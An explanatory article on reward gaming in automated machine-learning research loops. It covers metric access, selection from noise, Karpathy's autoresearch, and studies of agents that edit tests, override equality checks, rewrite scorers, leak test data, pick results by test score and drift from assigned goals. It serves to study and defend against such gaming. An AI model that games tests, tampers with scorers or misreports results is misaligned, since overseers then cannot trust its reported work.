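# Reward gaming in automated optimisation when the researcher can see the metric

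## What it means for an optimiser to see its own metric

Reward gaming means raising a score in ways that do not serve the purpose the score stands for. The AI literature more often uses the term reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes as using shortcuts that satisfy a task's formal requirements while violating its intended objective. The problem has become pressing in automated research, where AI agents run experiments in a loop and keep or discard each change according to a single number. If the search is designed by a person or another agent who can see that number, the whole process can drift away from its purpose and towards raising the number.

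*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) describes "autoresearch" as proposing changes to machine-learning code, running full training jobs and keeping the changes that improve the metric. Suppose a company wants a program that picks out complaints from its customers' emails. It gives an AI agent a training script and sets aside 5,000 emails, labelled by hand by its staff, for scoring. The first version sorts 80.0% of them correctly. The agent changes a setting that controls how fast the program learns, retrains it, sees a score of 80.4% and keeps the change. It then strips the punctuation from the emails, sees a score of 79.7% and goes back to the earlier version. By the next morning it has tried a hundred variants.

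The agent here is the optimiser, which proposes candidates and revises them in response to scores. The company's engineer is the designer, who sets up the search, meaning the instructions, the agent's code, the data and the stopping rule. The scorer is the code and data that turn a candidate into a score. The percentage is a parseable metric, a single number that a program can extract from a run's output and act on.

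Real systems look much like this. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a search for prediction models that are easy to interpret, the agent may edit only one file, runs two evaluations after each edit and logs every model's name, idea and scores for later reference. Its instructions also forbid memorising the answers to the interpretability tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of such loops to a reward signal that is "scalar and unambiguous", since the validation loss has either fallen or not. The score is unambiguous, but nothing in the loop checks whether next month's complaints will reach the right desk.

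### Degrees of access

Someone who says that an agent "can see the metric" may mean any of six things.

| What the optimiser has | In the email example | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The metric's name | It knows that accuracy counts | Favour methods that suit accuracy, for instance by neglecting rare kinds of complaint |
| The score | It reads 80.4% after a run | Keep lucky variants and steer by repeated trials |
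| The scorer's code | It reads the script that compares predictions with labels | Look for bugs and cases the script does not handle |
| The examples | It reads the 5,000 emails without the answers | Fit the program to the quirks of these emails, or label them itself |
| The labels | It reads the answers | Train on them or copy them out |
| Permission to edit the scorer | It can change the script or the answer file | Produce any number it likes |

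A scorer is open when the optimiser can read its code, examples or labels. It is hidden when it runs where the optimiser cannot reach it and returns a score, a single bit or nothing. The rows are not strictly ordered, since an agent may be able to overwrite a results file without having read a label, and a contest may publish its examples while keeping its code private.

Restricting an agent's access to its tests can reduce cheating, but it can also reduce honest performance. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the unit tests of existing coding benchmarks, the small programs that check a solution, so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent could then pass only by cheating. With permission to read and edit the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in one such set. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents also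 did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the solvable tasks and prevented edits, though agents could still write code that recognised a test case and returned the value needed to pass. When agents could submit repeatedly and learn which tests they had failed, their average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%.

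METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports similar evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's o3 on two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. The model gamed the task in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where the model could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests the visible scorer as one possible reason, but adds that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that the software around the model differed. The *ImpossibleBench* comparison is cleaner because it changed the access while keeping the tasks the same.

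The behaviour has persisted in newer models. *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026) cites METR's June 2026 finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. Among other things, the model built exploits to extract the answers from a hidden test suite, so an optimiser may be able to see a scorer that the designer believes is hidden.

Blocking one route also leaves others open. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks under four sets of permissions. When they scored each run with a clean outside copy of the evaluation code, the attacker gained nothing by rewriting that code but could still train on the test data. When they barred the training program from the test data, the attacker could still rewrite the evaluation code. Stopping both attacks required both defences. The scripted attacks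 show only which openings exist. The researchers also ran agents built on two open language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, with a prompt that asked for a better metric and did not mention tampering. These agents tried to alter the evaluation code in about half of the runs, and the logs record no attempt to train on the test data. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) now treats some protection of this kind, in the form of isolated workspaces and hidden data, as the default.

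### Five ways a score can rise

Suppose the score in the email example has risen from 80% to 84% but the program is no better at its job. This could have happened in five ways.

The agent may simply have kept the luckiest variant. Any score on a finite set of examples is the candidate's true accuracy plus an error that depends on which examples are in the set, so picking the highest score tends to favour candidates with favourable errors. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this selection from noise persists on private benchmarks because it needs only a comparison of scores. An optimiser can also exploit it deliberately by resubmitting the same or nearly the same work until chance produces a high score, a tactic called lottery-farming.

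In adaptive reuse, the agent chooses each new candidate using earlier scores on the same 5,000 emails. Each score carries a little information about those particular emails, so the candidates slowly come to fit them. Hardt and Recht (2021) show in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that if someone fixes k candidates before seeing any score on n examples, the largest error grows no faster than √(log k / n). If each candidate may depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k / n). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the error by about 1.7 in the fixed case and by 10 in the adaptive one.

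That worst case requires a contrived strategy, such as a majority vote over random guesses that happened to score well, and ordinary research has fared better. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by the original recipes, every model lost accuracy, but those that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. This held even though the newer models had more time to adapt to the old set. Hardt and Recht conclude that adaptivity had done less harm than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines what keeps the gap small when the researcher is an AI agent, which can tune to the validation samples implicitly or explicitly.

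Shortcuts in the data are harder to catch, because a fresh sample may contain them too. If most of the labelled complaints came through a web form that adds a footer, the program can learn to recognise the footer. It will then score well on any batch from the same collection and fail on complaints that arrive by another route. Hardt (2025) reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* the critics' charge that researchers build models that exploit such artefacts, so test results give a skewed picture of what the models can do.

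The program may also have trained on the emails that the company set aside for scoring. An agent that can read the labels can copy them into the training data, and an engineer can cause the same overlap by forgetting to remove duplicates. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's review of test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a similar problem called solution contamination, in which agents searched the internet for walkthroughs of security puzzles or looked up later versions of the code they had to repair.

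The number can also be false. METR caught o3 replacing the equality operation in a software library so that the scorer's comparison between the model's answer and the correct one always came out true. Hamin and Edelman found that in at least 4.8% of the logs they reviewed for one benchmark, agents crashed a server when the task was to break in through a particular flaw, and the scorer counted the crash as a success. A false number can also be an honest mistake. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes an AI research agent, notes that programming errors can inflate a validation score.

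An honest agent that follows its instructions will produce selection from noise, adaptive reuse and shortcuts without intending to, as honest scientists do. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) lists adaptivity among the main reasons why published findings are often false, and uses Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's phrase "garden of the forking paths" for it. Training on evaluation data and reporting a false score can happen by accident or on purpose. Lottery-farming and deliberate tampering require an optimiser that acts for the sake of the score.

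Some models seem to know when they are cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its exploits adhered to the user's intention, it answered no every time. This awareness doesn't affect whether a measurement is valid, so NIST, the US standards institute, judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. The model's intent does affect the remedy, because instructions to behave honestly can't remove sampling noise. Such instructions have had mixed results even against deliberate cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 92% to 1%, but METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on the task it tested.

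Goodhart's law goes back to a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary economics in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This happens because a measure and the goal behind it agree only imperfectly, so selecting hard on the measure favours cases where the two differ.

### The best of a hundred equal methods

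For selection from noise, simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Take a hundred methods, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and score them all on the same 5,000 examples. A single method's score varies around 80% with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0057,

or 0.57 percentage points. With this many examples the scores follow a bell curve closely, and the largest of a hundred independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the centre. The winner should therefore score about 2.5 × 0.57 ≈ 1.4 points too high, which would put 81.4% in the report for a method that is worth 80%. With 500 examples the standard error rises to 1.79 points and the expected excess to about 4.5.

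The upward bias in the best score depends more on the number of examples than on the number of candidates. On 5,000 examples, the best of ten candidates scores about 0.9 points too high, and the best of a thousand about 1.8. Xu and colleagues show that among equally good entries the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Keeping the expected excess under half a point for the best of a hundred equally good methods would take around 40,000 examples. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, uses the term "regressional Goodhart" for effects that come from an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal, and describes them as the easiest kind to beat because statistics can correct for them.

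All this assumes that the hundred methods err independently, so that knowing which examples one method gets wrong doesn't help predict which ones another gets wrong. Real candidates rarely do. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, where independent errors would have given 62%. Luck that all candidates share raises all their scores together and gives none of them an advantage. If every pair of the hundred methods above agreed on 85% of the examples, instead of the 68% implied by independence, the expected excess on 5,000 examples would fall from 1.4 points to about 1.0. The paper also found high similarity among models produced by automated searches, and variants that an agent makes by small edits to one file are probably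 even more similar.

Candidates also differ in quality, and a method that is clearly better wins without luck. Xu and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, when it had 173 entries. If all the entries had been equally good and independent, the top score would have been inflated by almost 5 points. Their estimate, which accounts for differences in quality and dependence between entries, is 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Even 0.9 points is large compared with the usual gains on SWE-bench Verified. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation, so a loop that keeps every improvement, however slight, will keep many that are due to luck.

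### Search, selection and final test data

The usual protection is to use separate data for searching, selecting and reporting. The optimiser reacts to scores on the search split. The selection split is only for choosing among finished candidates. The final test split is for reporting the result, and nobody tunes or chooses anything on it. In the email example, the agent would try its hundred variants on one set of labelled emails, and the engineer would score the best five on a second set and pick one. The accuracy reported to the company's management would come from a third set, because picking the best of five again selects on noise. If the five methods were equally accurate and independent, picking the best on 5,000 emails would inflate its score by about 0.7 points.

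Contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, separate feedback from the final result in this way. A public ranking runs throughout the contest, and the organisers use a separate test set only once, to determine the final order (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019). Research loops often lack this separation. The loop in *MAGNET* (2026), a system for training specialised models automatically, uses a single evaluation set to analyse errors, choose models and decide when to stop. The paper acknowledges the risk of adaptive overfitting and recommends a separate set for final reporting.

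*AIRA_2* cites earlier experiments that give an idea of how much is lost when agents choose their final submissions by validation score. On MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, researchers instead chose each agent's submission by its test score, which a real contestant could not see. This raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to the use of the same validation data for both the search and the final choice. Some of the gain must come from selecting on noise in the test scores, so better selection without those scores could not recover all of it.

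Even with clean data, researchers have to specify whether they are reporting the performance of the winning candidate or of the whole search procedure. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which candidate looked best on the examples that guided the search from how well the whole procedure would do on fresh data if someone ran it again and deployed the result. Without a search, the two questions have the same answer. Once the examples guide the tuning, the winner's score on them may not reflect how well the procedure would do on fresh data.

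### The designer as an optimiser

Separate splits keep the agent from optimising against the final test, but the engineer can still do so without changing the scorer. Suppose the final test gives 78%. The engineer rewrites the agent's instructions, reruns the search, gets 81% on the same test and keeps the new instructions. This is the same kind of search the agent runs, except that the candidate is the set of instructions and the final test split serves as the search split. An assessment of access to the metric should therefore cover the engineer as well as the agent.

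This happens in ordinary research without any ill intent. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) presents a model that beat the leading alternatives on validation data from unfamiliar environments but did worse than them on the test data. The paper suggests that such reversals are common but rarely published, because researchers who get a poor test result probably keep modifying the model until it does well on the test set.

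In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had AI agents invent both solvers for a hard logic problem and the objectives for ranking them. They argue that optimising the objective itself just moves the gaming problem up one level. Their search began with an expert objective that used curves fitted to smaller problems to predict how much computation large ones would need. This objective gave second place to a solver that had been tried only on problems of up to 320 variables, whose results happened to lie almost perfectly on the curve. A solver that had handled 1,810 variables came sixth. The researchers' remedy is a weighted vote among many objectives, which moved the barely tested solver down to 172nd. Yet a separate run using the expert objective alone led to the fastest solver in the study. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, agents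 edited the evaluation scripts and selected favourable results.

Designers can also be nested. In AIDE², an outer AI agent rewrites an inner agent and reads the inner agent's grade on held-out data, so that data guides the outer agent even though the inner agent never sees it.

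## Autoresearch, where the agent can read the scorer

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI agent experiment with training a language model. It runs and logs about a hundred experiments overnight. Others soon adapted it to tennis forecasts, economics and compressing large models. The agent can read everything that goes into its score and could change most of it.

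### One round of the loop

Karpathy (2026) lists three files that matter in *autoresearch*. The human writes `program.md`, which contains the agent's instructions. The agent edits `train.py`, about 630 lines of code that define and train the language model. The agent is not supposed to edit `prepare.py`, which downloads the data and contains the scoring function.

A guide to the code, also titled *Autoresearch*, sets out the steps of a round:

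1. The agent reads the instructions and the log of earlier experiments, and thinks of a change, such as a deeper network.
2. It edits `train.py` and saves the new version in git, a version-control system.
3. It runs `train.py`, which trains the model for five minutes and writes its output to a log file.
4. It searches that output for the line that begins with `val_bpb`.
5. If the number has fallen, it keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.
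6. It records the score and a short description in a table, whether or not it kept the change, and starts again.

The name `val_bpb` stands for validation bits per byte. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p. The scoring function adds up these losses over about 21 million tokens of validation text and computes

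bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text).

Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss into bits. For example, if a model gives probability 1/8 to a three-byte token, its loss on that token is 3 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Lower is better. Counting bytes instead of tokens makes the comparison fair between models with different vocabularies, because a larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which are each harder to predict.

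### What protects the score

The reading notes *karpathy/autoresearch* point out that nothing technical stops the agent from removing the time limit or hacking the evaluation function. They conclude that the instructions in the prompt were enough to prevent this, at least in this setup and with Claude as the agent. Karpathy advises users to start the agent in the project folder and "disable all permissions", by which he apparently means the requests for a person to approve each command.

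Making `prepare.py` read-only would not stop an agent from reporting a false score. When training ends, `train.py` calls the scoring function imported from `prepare.py` and writes the result to the log. An agent that can edit `train.py` can make it call a different function or print any number. The time limit has the same weakness, because `prepare.py` sets it to 300 seconds but the code that checks the clock is in `train.py`.

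The agent can also read the validation text, which `prepare.py` downloads to the same machine as the training text. In language modelling, this text contains the labels, because the label for each position is the next token. The agent therefore has the first five of the six kinds of access in the table above, and only an instruction prevents it from having the sixth. An honest mistake could also produce a false score. If an edit gave the network access to the token it was supposed to predict, the loss would collapse and the loop would keep the change.

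Some critics called autoresearch a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated tuning that Google and Microsoft have used for years. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, quotes Karpathy's answer that this is "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code", whereas AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. An agent that can write arbitrary code could also rewrite the function that computes the loss. A search over a fixed list of learning rates can't do that, though it can still overfit a validation set.

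### Gains that need no tampering

The easiest way to lower `val_bpb` without improving the training method is to change the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. `train.py` sets the seed to 42, and the agent may edit that line like any other. Because the loop keeps a change after a single successful run, the agent can try several seeds and keep whichever happens to score best.

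Autoresearch has produced gains that didn't hold up, at least on a small scale. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that some gains from one of Karpathy's sessions didn't replicate in the next, and quotes Karpathy's comment that "These things are fragile." The changes that failed to help a second time included gradually increasing the learning rate over the first 5% of training and switching to random seed 137. In a shared project with dozens of agents, one agent ran a hundred experiments to measure how much results varied with the seed. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports that many of the project's claimed improvements fell within that variation.

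Under the fixed time budget, a change can win by fitting more training steps into the five minutes. Karpathy wanted the budget because it makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, and he acknowledges that the loop will find the best model for a particular machine in that time. A chart of one session, reproduced in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, shows 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. One kept change, labelled "more steps", halved the batch (the amount of text the model processes before each update) from 524,000 to 262,000 tokens. The New Guard ran the loop on a smaller graphics card, starting with a model of 11.5 million parameters instead of the standard 50.3 million, and also found that more steps beat a bigger model.

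These gains are real, but they may hold only for short runs of small models. When Karpathy trained a larger model in nanochat, the project from which he took the training code, it trained best with a batch of a million tokens, twice the best size for the small model. The same doubt applies to a test by the chip company Cerebras, which gave two agents, GPT-5.4 and Codex-Spark, six hours each on the same type of card. Both found that the learning rate should start falling earlier in the run. Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026) takes this agreement as evidence that the loop finds real structure and not noise. The agreement does make luck a less likely explanation, but both agents were limited to five-minute training runs, so they may have found the best schedule only for runs of that length.

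The loop also scores everything on one validation file, with no separate splits for selection and final testing. adlrocha writes that Karpathy has acknowledged the risk of overfitting to it. With 21 million validation tokens, the choice of text probably adds less random variation to the score than the training run does, but the loop doesn't measure either source of variation.

### Whether Karpathy's gains carried over

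In the best-known run, Kahn reports, the agent carried out 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model and cut its training time by 11%. He recorded that test in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, where he credits "a private version of autoresearch", so the code that ran may have differed from the public files.

The leaderboard measures how long eight graphics cards take to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. The agent had searched for improvements on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied its changes to a 24-layer model, the training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is a much better test than measuring `val_bpb` on the small model again, because it changes both the model's size and the measure of success.

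CORE is noisy. In Karpathy's records, seven identical runs of the previous record-holder scored between 0.251 and 0.268, averaging 0.257. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269. If the new runs varied as much as the old ones, that difference is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The new version also reached a slightly lower validation loss, 0.71808 against 0.71854, after training on about 8% less data per parameter.

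Several of the changes also make sense on their own. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists a missing scaling factor that had left the model's attention too diffuse, and a component that had no regularisation, the usual guard against overfitting. It adds that all the improvements transferred to the larger model. The leaderboard tests the changes together, so it supports only the weaker claim that the package as a whole helps. The package could save 11% even if a few of the 20 changes did nothing or were slightly harmful.

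Other successes are harder to judge. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after running 37 experiments overnight on company data. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* cautions that neither his run nor Karpathy's was a controlled study.

### A loop that gamed tennis predictions

Neither Kahn's article nor Karpathy's leaderboard mentions any tampering with the score. Oak (2026), in *How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation*, describes a loop of his own that went wrong. This is one programmer's account of one run, but others can inspect the code on a public branch.

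Oak wanted to predict the winners of tennis matches. He had about 245,000 past matches for training and tested the model on 607 recent men's matches and 335 women's. The score was ROC-AUC, averaged over the two tours. It measures how well a model ranks wins above losses, with 0.5 for coin-flipping and 1 for a perfect ranking. A script started a series of agents running GPT-5.4, computed the score after each one and kept only the changes that improved it. The agents could not edit the data or that script, but they could edit the file containing the function that computed the score.

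The score started at 0.7454. The first agent gave men's and women's tennis separate settings, which added 0.55 percentage points, and by the eleventh iteration the score had reached 0.7609. Progress then stalled. When it resumed, the agents were building specialist models for narrow groups of matches, such as one round on clay courts. At iteration 22 an agent added specialists for individual tournaments, which raised the score by 0.91 points. One specialist covered Delray Beach, an event with perhaps five matches in the test set.

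Later agents added corrections to the finished predictions, each raising or lowering the model's log-odds by a fixed amount for a given tournament and round. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so moving a few matches past the others can raise it. For the Dubai quarter-finals the shift was 3.75, which multiplies the odds by more than 40. By iteration 33 there were 122 such corrections, and the score was 0.8523.

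Oak describes this as the loop learning to "rewrite the referee". He moved the scoring function to a separate file and made the script reject any run that changed it. This stops the agent from gaining by editing the scorer, but it would not have stopped the corrections he prints. They were part of the model's prediction function, so an untouched scorer would have given them the same high score. He also limited how extreme the predictions could be, but admits that a clever agent could work within those limits. Testing on new matches would be a better check, because there is no reason to expect a correction tuned to one year's results in Dubai to improve predictions for the next year.

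After the fixes, the score fell to 0.7449, slightly below where it had started. About 200 more iterations in cleaner loops raised it to 0.7611, which Oak regards as real progress. By a standard approximation, a score of 0.76 on this many matches has a standard error of about 0.016, roughly the size of the gain in the first eleven iterations. Two versions tested on the same matches share much of that error, so the later gain may well be real, but part of it probably comes from selecting versions that scored well by chance.

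Cerebras had a different kind of failure when it asked agents to run a very large model in 20% of its usual memory and left them alone overnight. The agents instead used twelve hours of computing to investigate how few of the model's components it needed to keep 95% of its accuracy. They tested this by switching components off without removing them, which made the model worse and saved no memory. A locked scorer would not have helped, because the agents had changed the goal. Cerebras returned the work to its original goal with separate folders for each experiment, more frequent checks and a person to redirect the agents.

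### The loop with a final test

Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, added the final test that autoresearch lacks. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) applies the loop to combining 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth into a single forecast. The plain average is famously hard to beat, because estimating a weight for each forecaster adds new errors.

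Shin and Francis Diebold had earlier proposed peLASSO, a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. It has two settings, and in their original paper they had chosen the best values with hindsight. The agent had to find a rule that would choose them from past data alone. The score was the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared forecast error, over 65 quarters from late 2000 to the end of 2016. The plain average scored 1.504, and peLASSO with settings chosen in hindsight scored 1.400.

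Shin kept Karpathy's division into files but had the evaluator run the agent's script, rather than the reverse. The evaluator gives the script only the data available before each forecast, so the script can't use later data by accident, and prints the score. The two aren't fully separate, because the evaluator loads the agent's code into its own process, where that code could in principle interfere with the evaluator. Shin acknowledges that the software didn't enforce the ban on editing other files, though he could check for edits afterwards.

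A log lists every attempt with its score and status (kept, discarded or crashed). Shin values this record because researchers who try many specifications seldom report them all. The agent also saved each version of its code, so he could recompute any score in the log. Outsiders can't recompute every score, because the public archive contains the logs and the final code but not the full version history.

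He ran the search three times with Claude Opus 4.6, for a total of 661 experiments. He assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after those runs, so the agent's workspace could not have contained it, and he scored the final methods on it once. The table gives each method's error divided by the plain average's error, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Run | Experiments | Search data, 2000–2016 | Later data, 2017–2025 | Later data without 2020 |
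|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three methods lost much of their advantage on the later data, and Run 3's lost all of it. The search scores did not show which method would fail, since Run 3 had scored better than Run 1. Run 2 had the most suspicious score, but its method also did best on the later data. It reached an error of 0.767 in the search, while Shin's instructions had suggested that a good method might reach 1.42 to 1.48. Oak now recommends pausing a loop when a gain is far above the recent average, and that rule might well have flagged Run 2. Most of the method's advantage came from one step, which corrects each forecast by 80% of the most recent error. Without that step, its relative error on the later data was 0.990.

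Thirty-six quarters are too few to settle how the runs compare with the plain average. The one-sided p-values for Runs 1 and 2 against that average are 0.18 and 0.13, and Shin treats them as descriptive. When he rebuilt the dataset with revised growth figures, those two results barely changed, but Run 3 went from 9% worse than the average to 4% better. With 2020 left out, Run 3 was still 20% worse.

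The logs also show that the agents left their assigned task. Shin had told them not to combine peLASSO with other methods, but had also encouraged "more radical approaches" if they ran out of ideas. All three began by tuning peLASSO, but Run 1 moved to weighting forecasters by recent performance and Run 2 to ranking them. Run 3 stayed closest to the original method and did worst on the later data. Shin also tested some intermediate versions. The one nearest to what he had asked for, an early version from Run 1, did 2.7% worse than the plain average. The agents had found two promising ways to combine forecasts, but no tuning rule for peLASSO that held up.

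Shin points out that no program could have enforced that instruction, because any script that produces forecasts will run and be scored, whatever method it uses. His protocol can only make the drift visible.

The later data may also not be entirely new to the agent. The agent never had the file, but Claude's training text may have covered growth in those years, and Shin calls the test a guardrail and not a proof. The test can also be used only once, because any revision based on its results would turn the same quarters into search data.

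## Systems that compute and report their own scores

In Shin's loop, the evaluator ran the agent's script and printed the score. Many automated research systems have no such evaluator and instead write their own evaluation code, choose which examples to run it on and report the result. Some also write the paper. The score can become wrong at any of these stages, and someone who reads only the finished paper is unlikely to notice.

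Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems of this kind, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting whichever metric looks best, and picking results after seeing the test scores.

The researchers invented a new task so that it could not have appeared in the training data of the systems' language models. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Because the researchers controlled the rule, the data and the difficulty, they could change one thing at a time and see whether the system's behaviour changed.

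### Easy benchmarks, leaked data and flattering metrics

For the benchmark test, the researchers built 20 datasets, each harder than the one before in a single respect, such as string length. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. The system had to choose four, knowing only the names and the best accuracy so far on each. The researchers had invented these accuracies, making them lower for harder datasets. In a further thousand runs per system, they left the accuracies out.

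Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% when it had no accuracies. A random choice of four from twenty would match the first four about once in 4,800 runs. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices almost evenly over five levels of difficulty when it had no accuracies. When it had them, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

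The system clearly preferred datasets with high scores, but this may not have been an attempt to look good, because a high previous best is harder to beat. The system was also instructed to explain how its chosen benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which could have encouraged it to choose favourable ones.

For the leakage test, the researchers flipped the labels of a random 20% or 30% of the examples. Nothing in a string predicts a random flip, so a model that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score means the model has seen the test labels or the system tested it on different data.

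One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs beat this 70% ceiling, scoring 71.0%. Five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs also beat it, three of them scoring 100%. Luo and colleagues found that the systems had tested on part of the data or made up new data in these runs. They found no training on test data. Invented data has no flipped labels unless the system adds them, which would explain the perfect scores. Agent Laboratory also invented a dataset in a run that stayed under the ceiling, and neither of its two papers mentioned the change of data. The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out too.

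Checking scores against the 70% ceiling can catch only large leaks. Nine of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 60%, little better than guessing. A system that used test scores to choose among such weak models might gain a point or two and still score well below 70%.

The metric test needed two measures that were equally reasonable but could be made to disagree. Both are weighted accuracies:

score = sum of the weights of the correctly classified strings / sum of all the weights.

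One measure weights each string by the number of different shapes in it, and the other by the number of different colours. The researchers mislabelled 30% of the test strings that contained all four colours, which lowered a simple baseline model's score to 61.6% on the colour-weighted measure and 66.6% on the shape-weighted one. In other runs they mislabelled strings with all four shapes, which made the shape-weighted score the lower of the two. A system that hides unfavourable results would report only the shape-weighted score in the first case and only the colour-weighted score in the second.

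Neither system chose the measure that made its results look better. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the less flattering of the two. It chose the measure while planning, before it had any results. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16 others it reported neither and used something else, such as the loss on the training data. These choices look careless rather than opportunistic, but a reader of the paper still wouldn't get the measure the researchers had asked for.

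### Choosing by the test score

The clearest fault was in how the systems choose among their experiments. Both systems run several experiments and use an internal judge, called a reward function, to decide which to develop or report. The judge has access to the plan, the code and all the results, including the test scores.

To find out whether the test scores affected the judge's choice, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, picking ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on validation had the worst test score. The judge chose ten times from each version. Since the two versions differed only in the test scores, any consistent change in the judge's choices must be due to those scores.

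| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

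The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation results almost half the time when the scores were reversed. The 200 choices in each column come from only 20 projects, so they are not independent, and the paper's tiny p-values overstate the certainty. The shift is still far too large to be due to chance.

The study doesn't measure how much this practice inflates the scores in finished papers. On the full test set of 10,000 examples, the effect may be small. If five methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and err independently, the best test score among them will be about half a point too high on average. If the system instead tests on an undisclosed subset of 500 examples, the excess rises to about two points.

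This can happen without any agent cheating. The instructions were to tune on validation data, but the systems' designers had let the judge see the test scores.

### Checking the logs and the code

Luo and colleagues propose that journals and conferences require the full logs and code of any research that an AI system has done by itself. To test the idea, they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an auditor. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and they planted the faults that had rarely or never occurred naturally.

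Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. Its accuracy improved most on data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, and rose from 53.5% to 70.0% on selection by test score. A paper that reports one good result doesn't show whether the system ran one experiment or fifty, so the auditor needs the logs to find the unreported runs.

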